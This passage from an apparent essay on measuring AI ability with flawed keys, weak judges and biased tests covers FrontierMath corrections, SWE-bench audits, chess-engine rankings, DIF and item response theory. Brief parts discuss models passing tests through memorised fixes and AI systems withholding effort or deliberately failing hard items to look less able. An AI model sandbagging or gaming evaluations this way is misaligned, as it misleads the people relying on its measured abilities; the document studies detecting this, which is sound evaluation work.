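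Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) states, "Model rankings on v2 are similar, but scores are higher across the board." The formula gives this result if the old keys mostly marked right answers wrong. A FrontierMath answer is often a large number or a complicated mathematical object, so a model that makes its own mistake is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer as the author. On most faulty problems, every model would then have scored zero whether it was right or wrong, which lowers all the scores by roughly the same factor.

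The size of the increase is less clear. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old version of Tier 4, the hardest tier, and at 72.5% on the new one. It attributes most of the rise to the corrections, but they can't explain all of it. The old tier had 50 problems, so 35% is about 18 correct answers. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.5 gained all 12 and lost none of its earlier successes, it would have solved 30 of the remaining 43, or 70%. The two figures come from different sources, so the rest of the rise may reflect different settings or random variation between runs.

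The errors did more harm to estimates of how much the models could do. In an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI found that AI models had collectively solved 57% of the problems. It allowed for further successes and for errors in 10% of the problems, and concluded that about 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. The actual error rate was about four times the assumed 10%, so some of the problems that looked too hard probably had a wrong key.

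Some models may have changed places even if the rankings are "similar", while others were too far apart for the errors to matter much. On the corrected Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's report on the new scores. On the easier tiers, Digital Applied gives GPT-5.5 Pro 87.7% and Fable 5 87.0%, with margins of error of about 2 points. A few wrong answer keys that favored one of them could decide their order.

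### Two judges for the same answers

The errors in FrontierMath were in the problems and their keys. Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, shows the effect of a weak grader. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) went through every problem, corrected many and set aside those unsuitable for automatic grading, such as requests for a proof. Five AI models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems. Two AI judges each compared the same answers with the key: Omni-Judge, a small model that the makers of Omni-MATH had trained for this purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

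| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Omni-Judge's score if its errors were equal for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | 87.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | 79.7% |

Gemini led Kimi by 3 points when GPT-5 mini graded the answers, but Kimi led by 3.6 points when Omni-Judge graded them. With more than 4,000 problems, both leads are too large to be due to chance, so anyone who saw only one set of scores would have had good statistical reasons to be confident in it.

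The last column shows what Omni-Judge's scores would be if it made errors at the same rates for every model. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but the totals they gave it differed by only 1.1 points, or about 44 answers. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini was right each time, Omni-Judge credited 95% of GPT-5's right answers and 23% of its wrong ones. Applying these rates to the other models keeps Gemini in first place. Omni-Judge's actual scores are far from those in the last column, so its accuracy must have varied between models.

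Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where neither the problem nor its key was faulty. It usually failed to recognise that the model's answer and the key were equal. For one problem the key was 1/2 + √93/6, and Omni-Judge rejected (3 + √93)/6, the same number written as a single fraction. In a harder case the key was a sum of n terms, and the model's answer was n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The mathematicians proved with the help of several AI models that the two are equal.

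This audit covered only GPT-5's answers, so it doesn't show directly which judge was right about Gemini and Kimi, but it does make GPT-5 mini's ranking much more credible. The judges also disagreed more on harder problems. On the easiest quarter, Omni-Judge gave Gemini 3.3 points less than GPT-5 mini did. On the hardest quarter, it gave Gemini 12 points less and Kimi 3.9 points more. A weak judge can therefore distort scores most on the problems that best separate strong models.

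The five judges in Patel and colleagues' item bank, most of them small, also had reference answers, and they agreed almost perfectly on the ranking. The difference may be that answers were easier to compare with the key there than in Omni-MATH, where the comparison can be a mathematical problem in itself. If right answers can take many forms, a judge still needs competence to grade with a key.

The better judge also depended on the key. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed only four pairs: 2 and 1, 3 and 1, and their reverses. GPT-5 gave a rule that produces infinitely many, including 9 and 2, which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini rejected the answer because its instructions were to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted it, but its explanation showed that it had not detected that the key was incomplete.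 The mathematicians found faults in the problem or its key in 14 of the 100 disagreements, so even a very good judge would have needed instructions that allowed it to overrule the key.

### Tests that reject working programs

Programming benchmarks replace the judge with automated tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a description of a bug to fix, and gets the mark if its version of the software passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%).

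In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One test file loads a function called get_annotation, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a model that fixes the fault but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

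OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500. A model that failed these and solved every other problem would score 83.6%, so the best score at the time, 80.9%, left little room to show further improvement.

If the tests had rejected everyone's solutions equally, they would have lowered the scores without changing the ranking. But SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects, and models may have learned the original fixes during training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The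 tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of the software.

Suppose model A solves 90% of the 418 other problems and none of the 82 faulty ones. Model B solves 85% of the 418 and also passes 31 of the faulty ones because it has memorized what their tests accept. A scores 75.2% and B scores 77.3%. OpenAI did not rescore models on a corrected version, so its audit doesn't show that the faults changed the order of any two real models. But it does show that the test probably didn't treat every model's right answers equally, which is the condition for the order to stay the same.

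### Ranking chess champions with a weaker program

Chess provides a more direct test of whether a weak grader can rank stronger players. In *Computers choose* (2006), Guid and Bratko used the chess program Crafty to compare 14 world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in 1886 to Vladimir Kramnik in 2006. Crafty analyzed positions from their world championship matches, searching 12 plies ahead (six moves by each side). For each position, Guid and Bratko took the difference between Crafty's evaluation of its own preferred move and its evaluation of the champion's move. José Raúl Capablanca, the Cuban champion of the 1920s, ranked first because he had the smallest average difference.

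Crafty's rating was about 2620, below that of many of the champions, and readers objected that it was too weak to judge them. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, argued that the method measured how closely someone played like Crafty. Crafty itself would therefore come first by definition, and among much stronger programs, the better ones would tend to rank lower. Riis, a computer scientist who had played competitive chess, found brilliant moves for which Crafty deducted points. Crafty, which measures its evaluations in pawns, deducted 0.41 pawns for a winning rook move by Bobby Fischer and more than two for a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov, which it did not rank among its 20 best moves.

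Guid and Bratko gave their theoretical answer in a reply printed with Riis's review. They assumed that each position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p, and the computer finds it with probability c. Each spreads its mistakes evenly over the inferior moves, independently of the other. The computer credits a player for choosing the best move if it has found that move too, or for choosing an inferior move that it has also mistaken for the best. The share of moves it credits is therefore

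pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)/n

Suppose three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions, and are graded by a computer that finds it in 70%. Each position also has ten inferior moves. The players' moves match the computer's in 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of positions. These scores are much too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the third player gets no advantage from being only as good as the computer.

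This is the formula from the beginning of the section, with s = c and f = (1 − c)/n. The order is right whenever c is greater than 1/(n + 1), so with ten inferior moves the computer would only need to find the best move in more than about 9% of positions. This low threshold depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose 40% of the second player's mistakes are the same as the computer's, and the other 60% are in positions where the computer finds the best move. The second player then scores 66% under the computer's grading, ahead of the best player's 63.3%.

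To check how far the ranking depended on the grader's strength, Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) reduced Crafty's search to depths from 2 to 12 plies. At 2 plies it looks only one move ahead for each side, apart from an extra search to settle unstable positions, and is far weaker than any champion. Capablanca still ranked first at every depth, and Max Euwe and Steinitz also kept their places. In 100 random samples of 500 positions each, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. They concluded that a program need not be stronger than the players to rank them sensibly, at least when the players' scores differ clearly.

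In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko also describe analyses with Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, all stronger programs than Crafty. At every search depth, all three ranked Capablanca first, then a control group of other champions and their opponents, then Euwe, then Steinitz. Rybka 3 also repeated the full comparison and gave a ranking similar to Crafty's. But it put Kasparov ahead of Anatoly Karpov, whereas Crafty had put Karpov ahead at every depth. Fischer also did significantly better with Rybka 3 than with Crafty.

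| | Crafty | Rybka 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | first | first |
| Karpov and Kasparov | Karpov ahead | Kasparov ahead |
| Fischer | lower | significantly better |
| Euwe and Steinitz | Steinitz last, Euwe just above | Steinitz last, Euwe just above |

Riis's prediction that a weak program would reverse the order of stronger players therefore did not come true for human champions. The changes do fit his other complaint, since he had found that Crafty undervalued the moves of two players, Fischer and Kasparov. Guid and Bratko accept that a program's style may affect the ranking to a limited extent. Karpov's and Kasparov's scores were also close, so a small difference in how the programs evaluated their moves was enough to change their order.

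Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta are more sceptical in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*. Many of the champions' relative positions varied with Crafty's search depth, so they saw no reason to treat the ranking at 12 plies as definitive, even if the extremes seemed secure. They also note that programmers may have tuned a chess program on some champions' games, which would bias it towards those players' styles. The programs might share such biases, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent graders.

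The ranking was stable from weak programs to strong ones, but it may have measured something other than the ability to win. Riis predicted that even with a stronger program, Capablanca would look better than an attacking player like Mikhail Tal, because quiet positions offer fewer chances to go wrong. Guid and Bratko also warn that Capablanca tended towards simple positions, which made a low score easier to achieve. A player may deliberately choose a slightly inferior move to create complications in which the opponent is more likely to err. A reader who wrote to ChessBase pointed out that Capablanca lost his title match against Alexander Alekhine.

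The chess studies are good evidence that a weak grader can distinguish players of clearly different strength, but Guid and Bratko had advantages that few testers have. Their programs evaluated every position on one numerical scale, and the researchers could average over thousands of moves. They could also replace the weak grader with stronger ones to see whether the order changed.

### Correcting a judge's errors

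A tester who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the observed score. Rearranging the formula gives

p = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

In the first example, A's observed score is 82%, s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so this gives 0.72/0.8, which is the true 90%. If the tester mistakenly uses s = 0.85, the result is 96%. To estimate the rates, someone has to grade a sample of answers reliably, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) used a random 10% of the data for this. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the uncorrected results overestimated how often Claude 4 Opus gave the better answer. The simple correction left margins of error too wide to be useful, but more efficient methods produced margins about a third as wide.

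Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of reliably graded answers a tester needs by more than half. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. A judge could reach that accuracy by accepting every answer, which would give the tester no information. In the most favourable case, the judge errs only by rejecting right answers, and the tester still needs about 56 reliably graded answers to get the precision of 100 without the judge.

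That result limits how much work a weak judge can save, but the judge's ranking may still be correct. The formula shows that a judge that makes many errors can preserve the order if its error rates are the same for every test-taker. A tester therefore needs to know whether the judge's accuracy changes as the test-takers improve.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found that judges trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate when grading stronger models' answers. They divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. They then trained three models as judges with three methods each, using only the weak group's answers. Each judge saw one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to choose the right one. All nine judges were less accurate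 on the strong group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the strong group's answers instead improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Singh and colleagues did not rank the models with these judges, so they did not test whether the drop in accuracy would change the order. The drop may also be due to an unfamiliar style of answer, not only to greater ability. Either way, a judge's error rates on last year's models are a poor guide to its error rates on new ones, so a tester who corrects a new model's score should measure the error rates again.

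Measuring grading errors requires reliable verdicts from another source. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines 15 AI judges that compare pairs of answers and finds that their biases differ. Some favour the answer they see first, for example, and others the second. It argues that a tester cannot remove such biases using the comparisons alone, because a judge can give the same verdict whether an answer is better or has some other feature the judge favours. The tester needs either a set of trusted answers or a paired design, which arranges the comparisons so that the effects of quality and bias can be separated. Where no proof checker or later outcome can supply the trusted answers, experts have to, and their own errors would then need to be equal for all the test-takers.

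## Separating ability from artefacts of the test

A score can be misleading even if the key is correct and the grader makes no mistakes. On the teacher's exam, one pupil may read slowly and run out of time, while another may have practised on last year's paper. Testers can detect many such artefacts without being able to solve the questions, but most methods rely on items or scores the testers already trust.

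### Changing one condition at a time

The most direct check is to change only the suspected artefact. If the teacher gives a random half of the class an extra hour and that half does much better, time pressure was holding scores down.

| Artefact | Affects | Check |
|---|---|---|
| guessing | people and AI | ask the questions without answer options |
| time pressure | people | give a random half of the group more time |
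| answer format | people and AI | ask the same questions in another format |
| coaching | people | add unfamiliar kinds of item and see whether the coached group's lead shrinks |
| language load | people and AI | reword the items more simply, or translate them |
| exposure to the items in training | AI | compare public items with private or newly written ones |
| prompt wording | AI | run the same model with several prompts |
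| tool access | AI | run the same model with and without each tool |
| token limit (a cap on how much text a model may produce) | AI | raise the limit and count the unfinished answers |
| withheld effort | people and AI | change what depends on the score, or briefly train the model on similar items |

Whether something is an artefact depends on the construct, meaning what the test is supposed to measure. Speed is an artefact on most mathematics exams, but it is part of what a typing test measures. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman et al., 2026) cites a review of 445 AI benchmarks, which found that about 22% had no definition of their construct. Without that definition, nobody can say whether a calculator gives a model an unfair advantage.

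Some of these effects are large. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) at first used a program that took the first letter it found in a reply as the model's answer. A better program changed the measured accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 26 percentage points and that of the average model by 5. Checking for such effects can take little computing power. *Measured or Real?* (2026) ran 15 small models under 32 configurations each on one consumer graphics card.

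A more able test-taker may also find a clue that the designer's check missed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal multiple-choice items filtered until Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the answer options, chose the right one only 20.4% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, also shown only the options, chose the right one 51.5% of the time on the same items. A score obtained without the questions can also come from favouring one letter. Llama 3.1 8B got 29.2% because it answered A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29%.

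Withheld effort is the hardest artefact to rule out. People may not try when the result doesn't affect them, and an AI system could give wrong answers on purpose. If training the system on a few examples raises its score sharply, it probably had the ability already. If the score doesn't rise sharply, the system may lack the ability or may still be underperforming on purpose.

### Comparing test-takers with equal scores

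Testers compare groups because they cannot change a person's first language or school to see how the score changes. They look for differential item functioning (DIF), which is a difference in success on an item between groups matched on overall ability. Without matching, an item could look unfair to a group that is weaker at the subject.

The usual method is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure. Suppose group A grew up speaking the language of the exam and group B learned it later. The tester takes 100 people from each group with the same score on the other items, and 80 from A and 60 from B answer the item in question correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 80/20 = 4 in A and 60/40 = 1.5 in B, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5, or 2.67. It would be 1 if the item were equally hard for both groups.

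ETS converts the ratio to a scale called delta by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. The result here is about −2.3, and the minus sign means the item is harder for B. ETS treats a delta of 1.5 or more in either direction as large if chance is unlikely to explain it.

The tester repeats the comparison at every score level and combines the results:

odds ratio = Σ(right in A × wrong in B / N) / Σ(wrong in A × right in B / N)

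N is the number of people at each level, and Σ means summing over the levels. The first level contributes 80 × 40/200 = 16 to the top and 20 × 60/200 = 6 to the bottom. If 50 of 100 people in A and 30 of 100 in B succeed at a lower level, that level adds 17.5 to the top and 7.5 to the bottom. The combined ratio is 33.5/13.5, or 2.48, and delta is about −2.1.

One combined ratio can hide the fact that an item favours group A among weak test-takers and group B among strong ones. Logistic regression can detect this by predicting success on the item from the matching score, the group, and an interaction that lets the group difference vary with the score.

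None of these calculations requires the tester to solve the item, but interpreting a flag often requires knowledge of the subject. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 items written for American school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to small topics that the test plan included on purpose. Removing those items would have changed what the test measured without making it fairer.

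DIF can also show how translation affects AI scores. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* found significant DIF relative to English on 48.3% of items in MGSM, a mathematics test, and on 31.8% in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The average shift in difficulty on MGSM was 1.14 logits, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to 24% or raise it to 76%.

### People and language models on the same items

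In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) compared six chatbots with 931 school students on a chemistry test and with over 4,800 people on part of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. In chemistry, the students and the chatbots had similar averages, about 71% and 76%, but very different results on single items. On item 6, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct, while on item 16 the figures were 43% and 92%.

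Logistic regression flagged ten of the 22 chemistry items and ten of the 40 entrance-exam items. Two chemistry experts reviewed the flagged chemistry items. The chatbots did better than students with the same overall score on items whose wrong options reflected common misconceptions, such as that table salt consists of atoms. They did worse on items with incomplete diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations.

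The Mantel–Haenszel procedure flagged many more items, and Zeinfeld and colleagues concluded that it was too noisy to use alone, but their results don't fully support this. The two methods gave opposite directions for all 20 items that both flagged, so one analysis probably has its sign reversed. When the researchers replaced the chatbots with random students, so that every flag was a false alarm, Mantel–Haenszel flagged about 3% of the items per run, below the 5% its significance test allows. A more serious limitation is that 20 runs of one chatbot are not 20 independent test-takers, so the results describe six chatbots, some of which may have seen the items in training.

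People and AI systems also had different strengths in *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024), which compared 155 quiz players with about 70 AI systems. The people were better at working out answers from indirect clues, and the large language models of the time were better at recalling particular events and places.

A strong model's difficulty estimates also cannot replace data on how hard an item is for people. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 best predicted how difficult reading and writing items were for students, while the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate their difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) mentions the same tendency in ten models on a Brazilian exam with 1,031 items.

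Items can favour some AI systems over others too. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rebuilt five benchmarks from the items with the least differential item functioning (DIF) between model families. The overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of the five benchmarks, nearly tied models swapped places more often than they did with comparable random selections of items. No family gained consistently, and the choice of items seems to matter mainly for close results.

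### A matching score that testers can trust

*Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, notes that DIF analysis assumes that the total score measures ability accurately, instead of assuming that men and women are equally able. If the same artefact affects most of the questions, it also affects the total score.

Consider an AI system that would normally solve half the items on a 40-item exam. It has seen 20 of them in training and remembers every answer, so it gets those 20 right and solves ten of the others. The tester compares it with people who also scored 30 and solved three quarters of each half:

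| | 20 items seen in training | 20 new items |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100% | 50% |
| people with the same total | 75% | 75% |

Every item now shows DIF. Half seem to favour the AI system and half seem to favour people, and a tester can't tell from the responses alone which half is fair. A tester who decided that the new items were biased against AI and removed them would be left with a test of memory. But a tester who knows which 20 items nobody outside the team had seen can use them as anchors. Matching people to the system on those items makes the system's advantage on the other half obvious.

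The tester can know that an item is new without being able to solve it. It is harder to know that the item is free of every other artefact, especially at the top of the ability range. If an AI system scores 39 out of 40 and no person scores above 36, there is nobody to match it with. Zeinfeld and colleagues left out people whose scores lay outside the chatbots' range, a rule that would exclude everyone in this case.

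### One ability or several

Ranking test-takers by one number assumes that one main ability explains their answers. Tests of dimensionality check whether it takes more than one ability to explain them. A tester can fit models with one, two or more abilities and see which best predicts answers left out of the fitting. Factor analysis and principal component analysis look for groups of items on which the same test-takers do unusually well or badly.

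Local independence can be checked more directly. Suppose that, among 200 test-takers of equal ability, 100 solve item 1 and 100 solve item 2. If the items are independent, about 50 should solve both. If 80 do, the items share something besides the ability, such as a diagram or a trick.

Two models with almost the same total can still differ in what they can do. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives the example of two versions of Llama 3 70B that scored 64.97% and 64.85% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. To find such differences, it places 1,348 models and the test items on one map, where a model does better on the items closest to it than its overall level suggests. Part of a model's score also depended on the form of the correct answer. When a single ability is estimated from many subjects, the subjects with the most items can dominate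 the estimate, as *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) points out for MMLU's 56 subjects.

AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
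|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the most popular answer is not a safe substitute for an answer key.

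Test-takers may agree on a wrong option simply because it is tempting. Such agreement doesn't by itself violate local independence, which concerns only whether answers are right. Chen's data are more direct evidence of a violation. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model with one common factor, fitted to how often pairs of models failed together, predicted about seven such problems.

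Chen attributes the excess to a cause of failure that all the models share. An error in the answer key or in the reading of answers would produce the same excess, and probably explains at least some of the 17, since the models included some of the strongest available. When Chen asked GPQA Diamond's science questions without answer options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them. This is much more often than with options, when at least one model can usually guess right.

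### The last few failures

Person-fit statistics measure how well one test-taker's pattern of answers fits their estimated ability. A common one uses the Rasch probability P of a right answer to each item. The tester scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtracts P, squares the result and divides it by P(1 − P). The average over all items should be about 1.

A test-taker with an ability of 3 has a 95% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0. Solving it adds 0.05 to the sum and missing it adds 20. If she misses one of 20 such items, as expected, the average is 1.05. If she misses four, it is 4.1, and the tester has reason to look for carelessness, a confusing format, withheld effort or a wrong key. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) uses a similar idea to detect chatbot answers on multiple-choice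 tests, because chatbots' patterns of success differ from people's.

Like DIF analysis, person fit doesn't require anyone to solve the items, but it does require reliable estimates of their difficulty. It can also miss careful cheating, because a system that deliberately failed every item above a chosen difficulty would produce a pattern that is normal for a less able test-taker.

The ranking of test-takers who score near the top of a test depends mostly on a few failures. Suppose test-taker A fails 1% of the items for lack of ability and another 3% by misreading diagrams, while test-taker B fails 2% for lack of ability and another 1% by misreading diagrams. A scores 96% and B scores 97%, so B ranks first even though A is more able.

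Tufino (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored almost zero on a few conceptual physics questions, mostly because they misread diagrams, not because they lacked the physics. Students' wrong answers were more spread out, but when a model failed a question it usually chose the same wrong option each time, so repeating the test would not have averaged out the errors.

Tufino could identify the cause because physicists understand the questions. When a test-taker is more able than everyone available to review its answers, a statistical flag still shows that a failure is unusual, but the reviewers may not be able to tell whether the test-taker reasoned badly, misread the question or noticed an ambiguity they missed.

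### Questions chosen because models failed them

Testers can also create an artefact when they select the items. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 public questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote for AI systems. Writers had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. The question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which human experts then reviewed.

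The first scores were very low, at 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8.0% for its o1. The organisers say that this was partly by design, and caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. A low score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model knows little about the subjects. Selecting questions that models fail also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* addresses this problem.

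Question selection can also change the ranking. Suppose models A and B are equally able and each solves 60 of 100 candidate questions, including 36 that both solve. If the organisers keep only the 40 questions that A fails, A scores zero and B scores 60%, because it solves 24 of them.

Released benchmarks usually rely on several models to select questions, which makes the effect on each model's score smaller. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) studies benchmarks that drop questions when enough models in a panel solve them. If the same answers are used for selection and scoring, a panel member's own vote can never raise its score. On the programming test BigCodeBench, taking part lowered a model's score by 4.07 percentage points in a panel of eight and by 0.39 in a panel of 96. In the panel of eight, a member still lost 1.24 points when Li scored its answers to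 a different version of the prompts.

Li also ranked 75 models on all the MMLU questions and on only those kept in MMLU-Pro, a harder version partly built with such a filter. The order differed for 261 of 2,775 pairs of models, far more than the 16 to 39 expected from random selections of the same number of questions. Most of these changes involved models that scored close to chance on the harder questions. Among the 35 models that scored clearly above chance, only seven of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random selections.

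Li did not analyse Humanity's Last Exam, but these results suggest that its filter does little to distort the ranking of newer models that score well above chance. These models may have a different advantage, because their developers could see the public questions. The organisers therefore list models released after publication separately and keep a private set of questions to check for exposure.

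The exam reports scores in eight domains, such as mathematics, chemistry and engineering. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) examines whether these are distinct abilities, using the answers of 29 models to 428 text-only multiple-choice items. It concludes that the items measure one general reasoning ability. The main evidence is a coefficient called omega, which was 0.998 on a scale where 1 means a single factor.

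That omega value is almost no evidence about the domains, because the formula assumes a single factor and its result rises with the number of items. Even if every item correlated only 0.3 with that factor, 428 items would give an omega of 0.98. The paper's results fit this pattern, with omega lowest for engineering (18 items) and highest for biology and medicine (122 items).

The other evidence is better but not conclusive. Domain labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, although chance alone would give about 1.6%. Ability estimates from the four largest domains correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with the overall estimate. But the overall estimate includes the same items, and any two skills would correlate strongly in a sample that ranges from small open models to Claude Opus 4.7. Once the general factor was removed, the average correlation between two items was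 −0.46, both within and between domains, though it should be near zero if the model fits. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the kind of correlation they used, which makes the result a poor check on whether one factor is enough.

The analysis suggests that these 29 models don't differ much in which domains they are best at, but it doesn't justify treating mathematics and chemistry scores as interchangeable, particularly among the best models. With so few models, Sharma and colleagues could not run the standard factor analysis that would have compared the two possibilities.

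They also found that the test measures less precisely above an ability of 0, where the strongest models are. This applies to the items they analysed, but they had removed 85 items that no model solved, and some of those might separate stronger models. They had also excluded eight models, disproportionately reasoning models, mostly for missing answers. Most of the remaining models were limited to 8,192 tokens per answer. In the organisers' tests, accuracy rose with output length up to 16,384 tokens, so the limit may have caused some of the failures.

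## Measuring ability above the hardest questions

Even with correct keys and no artefacts, a test can't show how far an able test-taker is above its hardest items.

### Test information

Testers can calculate how precisely a test measures at each level of ability. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, use the standard formula for the two-parameter model, in which each item contributes

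information = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of a right answer. Adding up the items' contributions gives the test information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

standard error = 1 / √(test information)

An item gives the most information about a test-taker's ability when they have an even chance of solving it. The table shows this for a test of 50 Rasch items (a = 1), all with difficulty 0.

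| Ability θ | Chance of solving each item | Expected failures | Standard error | Items of difficulty 0 needed for a standard error of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 | 0.28 | 50 |
| 2 | 88% | 6 | 0.44 | about 120 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.9 | 1.06 | about 710 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.1 | 2.85 | about 5,070 |

A test-taker with an ability of 4 gets fewer than one item wrong, on average, for lack of ability. A single miskeyed item lowers the score by one mark, so it affects the score at least as much as lack of ability does at that level.

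Suppose A has an ability of 6 and B has an ability of 4. With a perfect key, A scores higher 55% of the time, B scores higher 5% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 40%. Now suppose one answer in the key is wrong, and B makes the same mistake as the author while A gives the correct answer. A's expected score is then 48.9 and B's is 49.1, so one error puts B slightly ahead on average.

On this test, the best estimate of ability is the natural logarithm of the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Going from 24 right answers to 25 raises the estimate by 0.08 logits, but going from 48 to 49 raises it by 0.71, from 3.18 to 3.89. The formula gives no estimate for 50 right answers, because it would have to divide by zero.

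The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. The chance of a perfect score is 40% at an ability of 4, 88% at 6 and 98% at 8. It keeps rising with ability, so a perfect score has no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

Testers can get a finite ability estimate for a perfect scorer by adding a prior, which is an assumption, made before the test, about how ability is distributed. If they assume a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability is 2.8. With a standard deviation of 2 it is 3.9, and with 3 it is 4.6. The test answers are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the assumption. Under any one prior, everyone with a perfect score gets the same estimate, so they remain tied.

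### Harder items and tests for older pupils

The simplest remedy is to use harder items. If the tester replaces 25 of the 50 items with items of difficulty 4, the standard error at an ability of 4 falls from 1.06 to 0.39. At an ability of 0 it rises from 0.28 to 0.39, because half the items are now too hard for test-takers at that level. If the answer keys for the new items are right, the tester can rank two test-takers who both attempt those items, even if the estimates of the items' difficulty are rough.

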